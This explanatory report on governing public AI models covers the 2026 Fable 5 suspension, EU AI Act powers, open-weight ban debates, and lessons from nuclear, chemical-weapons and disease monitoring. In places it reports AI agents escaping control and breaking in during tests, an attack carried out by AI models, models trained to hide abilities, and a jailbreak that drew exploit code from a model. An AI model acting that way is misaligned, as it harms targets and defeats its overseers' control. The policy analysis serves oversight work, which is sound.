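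### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports.

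According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards. The prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's order gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so a narrow restriction led it to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need identity checks. A monitor that might recommend limiting a model to certain users should ask developers about these checks well before it needs them.

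On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day. The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often.

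The suspension may well have kept nothing from attackers. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If so, the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, while attackers could do the same work with other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department, especially since foreign nationals regained access along with everyone else.

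The order led Anthropic to repair the bypass in about two weeks and promise officials earlier access to future models. It also shows how much control a government has over a closed model whose developer is on its territory. The government could stop the service almost at once and restore it almost as quickly.

### Opening a model to a few users first

A developer can avoid a sudden suspension by releasing a model to a small group first and adding users as confidence grows. Axios reports that in late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

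When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it restricted what the model would do as well as who could use it. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, an Axios report from that day, only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began offering customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

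This arrangement keeps most of the model useful to the public, and OpenAI can widen or narrow the group at any time. It depends on the filters working and on OpenAI choosing the right testers. For an open-weight model, the arrangement works only before publication, as when Z.AI let selected security partners try GLM-5.3 first.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

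The Commission normally proceeds in stages, first sending the developer a legally binding request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that it can evaluate the model itself if the replies are insufficient. It can bring in independent experts instead. It can then ask the developer to meet its legal duties or reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

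#### How the powers apply to open weights

These rules apply to developers that give a model away as well as those that sell it, and to foreign developers that place a model on the EU market, according to European Commission guidance. An open licence can exempt a developer from some paperwork, but according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), this exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Moonshot or Amazon could therefore receive an order to withdraw an open-weight model.

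An order would still not cover many of the files. The Commission addresses it to the model's provider, and under the 2025 guidelines someone who uploads a lightly altered derivative is usually not a provider. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have a transition period. A recall makes little sense for weights, because the publisher of a free model usually doesn't know who has it.

The Commission might achieve more by approaching the companies that distribute AI tools. On the first day of the ban on sexual imagery, it used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about apps that digitally undress people in photographs. Its direct powers under that law cover only the largest platforms, so a national regulator would normally oversee a model hub.

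#### Use of the powers so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents model developers and saw the supervision at first hand. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48.

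When asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's break-ins and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg.

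By then the Commission had not fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. Its first large case may also depend on a question that has little to do with public models. The break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, and the Act exempts some research before release. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One argument against applying it is that developers of the riskiest models must assess risks that arise during development.

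Staffing is another limit. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people in August to monitor AI companies. These staff could follow a few dozen large developers, but not the thousands of models that users upload every day.

### What a delay costs

Suppose people download a new open-weight model 50,000 times a day. A full evaluation takes 22 days, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2, and the hub needs two more days to decide on removal. By then, people have downloaded the model 1.2 million times (24 × 50,000).

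Far fewer people will have the model than the 1.2 million times it was downloaded, because hubs count repeated requests for the same files. A company that starts new servers every morning may download the files each time, and software developers run automatic tests that download a model, try it and delete it. If each holder accounts for ten downloads on average, there are 120,000 holders, and many of them won't keep their copy.

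This correction helps less than it seems to, because one retained copy is enough to make the model public again. If one holder in 10,000 would upload the files elsewhere after a removal, 120,000 holders would produce 12 new uploads on average, and the chance of no new uploads would be about 1 in 160,000. To keep the chance of a new upload below 50%, the hub would have to remove the model before it had about 6,900 holders, a number it would reach in roughly 33 hours at 5,000 new holders a day.

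No full evaluation finishes that quickly, so keeping a model out of circulation would require either the hub to act on the screening result alone or the developer to wait before publishing.

Removing a model late can still reduce the number of new users, but how much depends on how long interest lasts. If daily downloads halve every week, 91% of a model's total downloads occur in the first 24 days, and removing it after that prevents only the remaining 9%. Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, stay popular for much longer. Removing such a model would interrupt a lot of use, most of it probably lawful.

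### The dispute over banning open weights

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the most direct case for bans. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he objects to the US government's exemption of open-weight models from its testing programme and argues that a safety review has no force unless a ban follows a failed test. But he calls banning all open-weight models a terrible idea.

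MacCarthy argues that users need a hub to supply a model's weights or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A banned model would become as unattractive to an ordinary business as stolen credit cards. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects American companies and researchers to lose access while criminals abroad download the files. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people still get them.

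MacCarthy is right about ordinary businesses and many casual users, but he underestimates the other ways of getting and running a model. People can share models by torrent without a hub, run smaller ones without a cloud company, and download models from China's ModelScope, which is outside US jurisdiction. He concedes this last point and wants the United States and China to cooperate on it, as their police already do against child abuse networks and online scams.

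How much a ban would help depends on who causes the harm. Thousands of casual users make sexual deepfakes, and most of them would probably give up if the tools took effort to find. A ban would hardly hinder a state's hackers. Someone with a grudge who wants to grow a virus is somewhere in between. A model might help such a person more than it would help an expert, but someone with few technical skills may also fail to find a banned model or get it running. An imperfect ban could therefore still prevent some of these attempts, although nobody has measured how many.

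In July 2026, however, more than twenty companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, warned policymakers in a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight AI. They said such restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, Mint reports. Several of the companies profit from open models, and the word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. It is not clear that they were objecting to MacCarthy's narrower ban on models that fail a test.

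Their best evidence came from that month's attack on Hugging Face, when American models refused to help and the staff turned to a Chinese one, GLM 5.2. They ran it on the company's own computers under a licence that requires no registration and sets no limits on use. Straight Arrow News reports that the staff used it to contain the attack as well as analyse it. Nvidia launched an alliance of technology companies on 27 July to build open security tools, and cited the incident as a reason.

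The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle malicious code without refusing, but not that everyone must be able to download one. Hugging Face could have used a closed model with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos, if Anthropic had already approved it as a user. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and many hospitals and small firms would never apply. Foreign defenders also want their own copy because no government can switch off a model on their own servers. In June, a US government order cut them off from Fable and Mythos overnight.

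A ban on GLM 5.2 would also not have prevented this attack, which OpenAI's closed models carried out. The case for banning an open-weight model is strong only if the model gives attackers something they can't already get and defenders have another tool that works as well.

### What a fair procedure needs

If a model is restricted wrongly, its developer can lose customers and defenders can lose a tool. Governments that distrust one another also have to find the decision convincing. Each restriction therefore needs a published threshold, evidence, a hearing, a route of appeal and an expiry date.

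#### A threshold that everyone knows in advance

Anthropic complained after the Fable order that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
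- how easily someone else could find it

The technique in the Amazon report would score very low on the first, according to Anthropic's tests. The companies that would face the restrictions are writing this standard, so governments should check it before adopting it.

Open-weight models need a different standard, because anyone can remove their refusals without having to find a jailbreak. A monitor should therefore judge them by what they can do once altered. It could make the most dangerous version of a model that it can, and recommend restriction if that version exceeds a fixed danger level and no model already free to download is equally capable. The drawback of the second condition is that one dangerous release would exempt all later models of the same ability from restriction. But restricting those would keep little from attackers, and the monitor would still publish a warning about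 each of them.

#### Evidence and a hearing

Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence from the US government. The monitor should give a developer the test settings and full results, so that the developer can repeat the test and point out mistakes. If this material includes a working attack, the monitor can send it privately and publish a summary.

EU law already gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights that makers of ordinary products have, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Authorities must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In the download example, the model would be downloaded 700,000 more times in those two weeks. In urgent cases, authorities may act first and hear the company promptly afterwards.

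A monitor should use that exception for open weights. The hub would pause downloads based on a preliminary result, and the developer would get a hearing within a few days. If the result was wrong, the hub could restore the files at once, and users would have lost about a week of access. Many uploaders of derivatives are anonymous, so the hub would need to post the notice on the model's page and accept replies from anyone who uses the model.

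#### Appeal and expiry

DeepSeek could challenge the Italian order in an Italian court within 60 days. No court would have authority over an international monitor, but states or hubs would impose the restriction, so a developer could challenge it in the courts of the country concerned. The judges would need access to the monitor's evidence, and courts in different countries might disagree about the same model. A joint appeal panel would reduce that risk if its members had no ties to the developer or its competitors.

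The Italian order had no end date, and the restriction on Fable lasted until the government was satisfied. Neither is a good precedent for open-weight models, because they catch up with the best closed models in about four months and with each other even sooner. A restriction could therefore end automatically after 90 days unless the monitor repeats its tests and shows that both conditions still hold. By then, software makers may have fixed the flaws that the model could exploit, or another free model may be able to do the same things.

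## Nuclear, test-ban and chemical-weapons monitoring compared

Three international bodies already do some of the work for weapons that a monitor would do for AI models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear explosions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates reported attacks. All three have members that deeply distrust one another, as an AI monitor would.

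| | IAEA | CTBTO | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it learns of a problem | States' declarations, inspections, outside information | Signals at its own stations | States' declarations, inspections, reports of attacks |
| How it tests | Counts, measures and samples nuclear material | Analyses tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces | Sends samples to designated laboratories |
| Who judges | Its Board of Governors | Each member state | Member states; since 2018, an OPCW team can also name attackers |
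| What can follow | Report to the UN Security Council | Very little until the treaty is in force | Suspension of a member's rights, referral to the UN |

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons agree to tell the IAEA what nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors compare these declarations with each plant's own records, count items such as fuel assemblies and measure some of them. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. The IAEA Bulletin (1999) likens the method to financial accounting. That year the agency supervised more than 900 facilities and carried out just over 2,200 inspections.

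Nuclear inspectors' targets depend on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a state could make the parts. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to build one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

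| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older IAEA rule that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the diverted material into weapon components. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal far more often than a store of low-enriched uranium.

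Even frequent checks can miss a theft at a large plant. Inspectors add the opening stock to the deliveries, then subtract the shipments and the closing stock. Whatever remains is unaccounted for. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, and the balance has a standard error of 1%, or 8 kg. A missing significant quantity would look like an ordinary measurement error. To catch such a loss 95% of the time, with false alarms in only 5% of years when nothing is missing, inspectors would have to reduce the error to about 0.3%.

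### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

For about 20 years, the IAEA mainly checked declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time (Arms Control Association, *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*). These checks seemed to go well in Iraq. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that the agency's reports from before the Gulf War had not indicated any significant diversion (Hansard, 1991).

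Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme that came to light after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered new inspections. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes how this happened. On 18 April 1991 Iraq said it had nothing to declare. Nine days later, after the agency asked for clarification, Iraq declared some material and facilities. In late June, Iraqi officials refused inspectors entry to two sites and removed equipment, but photographs strengthened the inspectors' suspicion that the equipment was for enriching uranium. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had explored four enrichment technologies. On 18 July the agency's Board found Iraq in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

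Iraq hid most of its work at undeclared sites, but the agency reported in August that Iraq had also produced and separated undeclared plutonium inside facilities that inspectors had been visiting. Regular visits to a known site did not guarantee that inspectors knew everything that went on there.

The IAEA says that before the war the press had speculated about secret activities, but national governments held what little other information existed. The post-war inspectors received some of that information and had far greater powers than usual. In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, one of them calls these "dream conditions for verification". Ordinary inspectors could visit only agreed points in declared facilities.

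The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also take environmental samples at other locations, since nuclear work leaves traces. These powers help them check that a state's declaration is complete, in addition to the older checks that it is correct.

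If the agency finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material, it can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that the agency had reached this conclusion for 72 countries by the end of 2020. But the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that the protocol is voluntary. Iran, which worried many governments, applied it provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, when inspectors lost the extra access it had given them.

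#### Declared and undeclared models

An AI monitor should copy the search for undeclared activity by comparing any registry with the models it finds on hubs and forums. It should also follow up information from governments, provided it runs its own tests on the model before publishing anything.

Nuclear material accounting would not work for AI model weights. It can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the plant then has 8 kg less than before. Copying a model's weights leaves the developer's files unchanged, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. A threshold like the nuclear "significant quantity" would not be useful either, because one complete copy is enough to make any number of others.

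The IAEA's rule about detection time applies in principle to open-weight models, but it sets a very short deadline. The equivalent of conversion time is how long a user needs to remove a model's refusals or add a dangerous skill. Removing refusals can take only dozens of training steps, whereas CAISI needed 22 days to evaluate GLM-5.2. A monitor that followed the rule would therefore have to finish its worst-case test before the model was published.

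### The CTBTO's sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996, and 187 states have signed it, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 specified states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission has nevertheless built most of the monitoring network and runs it provisionally.

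According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations had passed certification. Seismic stations measure ground tremors, hydroacoustic stations measure sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations measure very low-frequency sound in the air. Together they can locate an explosion. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that it was nuclear.

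The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, although the country never signed the treaty. The CTBTO (2026) said on 6 February that the network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told reporters in April that "we are way less confident" below that level, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

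#### The dispute over Lop Nor

The CTBTO sends its data and analyses to its member states, and helps those with few specialists set up national data centres to interpret them. Each state decides for itself whether another has broken the ban. The CTBTO also comments on some events. In late 2024, after people on social media claimed that two tremors in northern Iran were secret nuclear tests, it reported that the tremors were consistent with earthquakes.

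The limits of this arrangement became clear in February 2026, when US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 720 km away. He said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion, and that China had set it off in a large underground chamber to weaken the tremors. China called the allegation entirely unfounded, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

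The station belongs to the CTBTO's network. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed in a second statement, on 17 February, that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the organisation could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, says that either a test was too small for the network to identify, the data centre missed it, or no test took place.

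An on-site inspection might settle the matter. The treaty provides for inspections at short notice, but states cannot order one until the treaty enters into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). Formal consultation and confidence-building measures, two other ways of resolving doubts, are also unavailable for now, according to Rudaw. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its own detection of small nuclear blasts.

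#### Sharing the evidence and leaving the verdict to states

The CTBTO's history suggests that states could start an AI monitor without waiting for a treaty. They could agree on shared tests and publish results while still negotiating restrictions. But a body that starts provisionally depends on its members' goodwill. The CTBTO's members adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 that doesn't rise with inflation, even though more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025 and some equipment is too old to keep running. An AI monitor would have fewer remote buildings to repair, but it would have to replace its tests much more often than the CTBTO replaces its equipment.

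The monitor should also leave decisions about restricting a model to each government. It could publish only the model's score, margin of error and worst-case estimate. Singapore and the United States might reasonably reach different decisions from the same result. A government would then find it easier to accept a test of its own country's model, because agreeing with the score would not commit it to a ban.

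The monitor should publish its detection limit, as the CTBTO does with its 500-tonne limit for nuclear explosions. It could state, for example, that it screens every model above 20 billion parameters on three named hubs and expects to catch 70% of the dangerous ones. Readers would then know that a smaller model may be unsafe even if the monitor has reported nothing about it.

Automatic remote detection does not work for AI models because copying weights gives off no physical signal. AI test results also depend more on the testers' methods than seismic recordings do, so the monitor would have to share its test settings as well as its scores.

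Unlike the CTBTO, the monitor could not safely send all its raw data to every member. The log of a successful hacking test would help an attacker, whereas a seismic recording doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

Disputes over test results for open-weight models would be easier to settle than the dispute over Lop Nor. Nobody can repeat the events of June 2020, but any government that doubts a model's test result can download the same files and run the test again. In effect, every country has a right of inspection without a treaty. For a closed model, a sceptical government could usually repeat only the tests that were run through the model's public service.

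### The OPCW's laboratories

The OPCW's chemical tests offer the most direct model for an AI monitor. The organisation inspects declared chemical plants, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones, and takes samples there or at the scene of a suspected attack. It sends the samples to designated national laboratories, which have proved they can find the relevant chemicals. In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries were designated for environmental samples such as soil, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026).

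To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and good grades in its last three proficiency tests. In most cases, it must take at least one test a year. The OPCW adds undisclosed chemicals to samples, and the laboratories try to identify them. A slide presentation by Atas describes a test with six samples and 15 days for analysis and reporting. Often one or two of the chemicals are not in the standard databases. A laboratory fails if it submits its report late or reports a chemical that is not in the sample, however many others it identifies correctly.

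A laboratory passes if it gets three As, or two As and a B, over three tests. For example, a good laboratory with a 90% chance of an A and an 8% chance of a B in each test would pass about 92% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.08). A weaker laboratory, with a 60% chance of an A and a 20% chance of a B, would pass only about 43% of the time.

The OPCW publishes each laboratory's grades by name and suspends or removes laboratories that do badly. Four were under suspension in March 2026, presumably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, since only they had received a C or a D. Laboratories in China, Iran, Russia and the United States all had As in their latest tests, so a government that dislikes a finding cannot easily claim that only its rivals have competent laboratories.

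#### Split samples

Investigators divide a sample from a suspected chemical attack and send the parts to at least two designated laboratories. An inspected state can keep a portion for its own analysis. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, each laboratory receives three unlabelled containers holding the real sample, a control and a blank. Analysts who wanted to please their government could not be sure which result to falsify, because they don't know which container holds the real sample.

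The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories worked on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. The secrecy protects the laboratories from pressure, but the public has to trust the OPCW's choice of laboratories.

#### Who was responsible in Syria

The laboratories can identify a nerve agent, but not who released it. During the Syrian civil war, OPCW investigators at first had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not to identify who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN team took on that second task in 2015, and blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. In 2017 Russia, the government's ally, used its Security Council veto to block an extension of the team's mandate.

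OPCW members, who have no veto, voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation name attackers itself. In January 2023 its new investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018 and killed 43 people. Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected this finding. Two former OPCW inspectors had already criticised how the organisation handled evidence from Douma, but the OPCW stood by its conclusions. Much of the argument was about how the gas cylinders had got there, which chemical analysis cannot show.

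Identifying a danger and identifying an attacker would also be separate tasks for an AI monitor. If it published both kinds of finding together, a dispute over blame could discredit a sound test result. It should probably report only what a model can do and leave attribution to national investigators. The OPCW vote is a good argument for letting a majority decide on the monitor's own tests, since a unanimity rule would let a single government stop an inconvenient inquiry.

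#### A proficiency test for AI laboratories

The monitor could copy the OPCW's tests of laboratories quite closely. An organiser would take an open-weight model and train one copy to have a specific skill that appears only under certain conditions. The skill, such as exploiting an invented flaw in a practice program, should be a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Each laboratory would receive the altered copy, the original and another derivative without the skill, all unlabelled, and have two weeks to report what each model could do. Claiming to find the skill in a model without it would count as a failure, as false positives do in the OPCW's tests.

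The first results might be poor, as they were in AISI's exercise with models trained to hide their abilities. But regular tests would show which laboratories were improving and which methods they used. The tests should be open to any country, including China, which is outside NAAIMES. Governments in different blocs would find it harder to dismiss a threat report if laboratories from each bloc had passed the same tests and then confirmed the result.

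Samples are even easier to split with model weights than with chemicals. A soil sample runs out, but any number of laboratories can test identical files and confirm by their digital fingerprint that they have the right ones. Hiding a sample's identity would be much harder than with chemicals. Testers could often recognise a well-known model from its layout or its style of answering, so a laboratory under political pressure might know which result its government wanted.

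Another weakness is that the organiser knows the right answer only for skills it has planted. A chemist can compare an unknown substance with a reference sample, but there is no reference for everything a model can do. A laboratory could find every planted skill and still miss a dangerous ability the model acquired in ordinary training. Passing the test should therefore qualify a laboratory to take part, but its reports on real models would still need a statement of confidence and a check by a second laboratory.

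### The argument over the nuclear analogy

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the most advanced AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA" to inspect them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 against treating AI as a non-proliferation problem. They said the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep making it easier to use. If so, inspectors would have to watch more and more organisations to enforce the same limit.

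Scher and Thiergart (2024) respond to this kind of objection in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They accept that software is hard to control but point out that large training runs need specialised chips, which few companies make. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. To learn what the chips were used for, they could ask for a record of the work and rerun part of it at a facility that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think such checks are probably feasible if governments are determined enough, though most of the methods still need years of development.

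They also acknowledge a problem close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor raise. Developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and more efficient methods may let them train equally capable models with less computation. Inspectors might then have to watch fairly small data centres. That would be more intrusive and expensive than watching a few large ones, but chips would still be a scarce material that inspectors could count.

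The reply is therefore reasonably strong for training, but it doesn't solve the problem of published weights, because running a trained model takes far less equipment than training it. Scher and Thiergart themselves consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use. The most promising method they describe is to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, which is no longer possible once a developer has published them.

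The analogy is more useful for closed models, where testers cannot easily confirm that the version they evaluated is the one customers receive. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a protected area of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, without revealing the weights to the testers or the tests to the developer. The chip could then confirm that the developer was using the same weights in its public service, much as an IAEA seal shows that nobody has opened a container. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and that methods for evaluating models are still immature. Even with confirmation that they had tested the right model, testers could still have missed some of its capabilities.

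## Disease, drug, aviation, finance and software warning systems compared

New viruses, drugs and software flaws appear every week, often from a source that no government was watching. The systems that track them are therefore a closer precedent for monitoring public AI models than weapons inspections are. Aviation and finance offer a different lesson, because their international bodies have no police or courts and must press governments to act.

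### Influenza laboratories and the search for outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1952. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counts 152 national centres, seven collaborating centres, four regulatory laboratories and 12 laboratories that specialise in H5 bird flu. The national centres collect samples from patients, analyse them and send a selection to the collaborating centres for closer study. Twice a year, the WHO uses the results to recommend which strains vaccines should contain.

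Because the network runs all year, its staff and equipment are ready when a new virus appears. According to WHO, the national centres became the main places for COVID-19 testing. Nepal's centre was the country's first reference laboratory for the virus in January 2020.

The network relies heavily on a few contributors. Countries that received influenza funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supplied about 71% of the specimens used for the vaccine recommendations. In 2019 only eight of the world's 17 influenza zones sent enough specimens in time to reliably identify a changed virus. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which puts its support for the network in doubt.

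Contributors also want something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed that companies using the network would help pay for it and promise some of their products for use in a pandemic.

#### Reading the news for signs of disease

The WHO also looks for outbreaks that nobody has reported to it. Its Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of websites, according to WHO's *Collaboration*. More than 110 member states use EIOS, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*.

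*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023), written by WHO staff, describes how analysts compare a suspicious report with other sources and past trends. They can discard it, watch it for up to two weeks or ask the country to confirm it. Staff at WHO offices in 147 countries and territories can often check a report with the health ministry by the next day. If the danger looks serious, a fuller risk assessment takes another two or three days.

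Most of what the software collects is irrelevant. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports that analysts collected 99,945 items between June and October 2023 and found 2,844 signals among them. Of those signals, 425 proved to be events that might threaten the country, or about one for every 235 items collected.

Adding sources can create much more work while improving detection only slightly. When Germany's public health institute tried a wider selection over two weeks in July 2023, the number of articles to screen rose from 1,138 to 35,546, but its staff found threats only slightly sooner and missed slightly fewer. A body monitoring AI models would probably get a similar result if it followed every forum where people discuss them, so it should regularly check which sources have led it to a dangerous model and drop the rest.

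#### Deadlines and the emergency declaration

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require governments to assess urgent health events within 48 hours. Governments must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

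The WHO can also act on a news report or a warning from another country. It asks the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can tell other states what it knows. It normally informs governments through a closed website and the public through separate outbreak reports.

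The highest alert under the 2005 rules was a public health emergency of international concern. The WHO's director-general declares one after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. The country can object but has no veto. The director-general also issues recommendations on matters such as travel and testing, but governments are free to ignore them.

#### How the alarm worked for COVID-19

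A review that the WHO's members requested, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), reconstructed the first months of the pandemic.

| Date | Event | Days since the WHO learned of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes | 0 |
| 3 January 2020 | It formally asks China to verify the reports | 3 |
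| 5 January | It alerts all governments | 5 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts publicly confirm that people are infecting each other | 20 |
| 22–23 January | The expert committee splits over declaring an emergency | 22–23 |
| 30 January | The director-general declares one; 18 other countries have cases | 30 |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic; 114 countries have cases | 71 |

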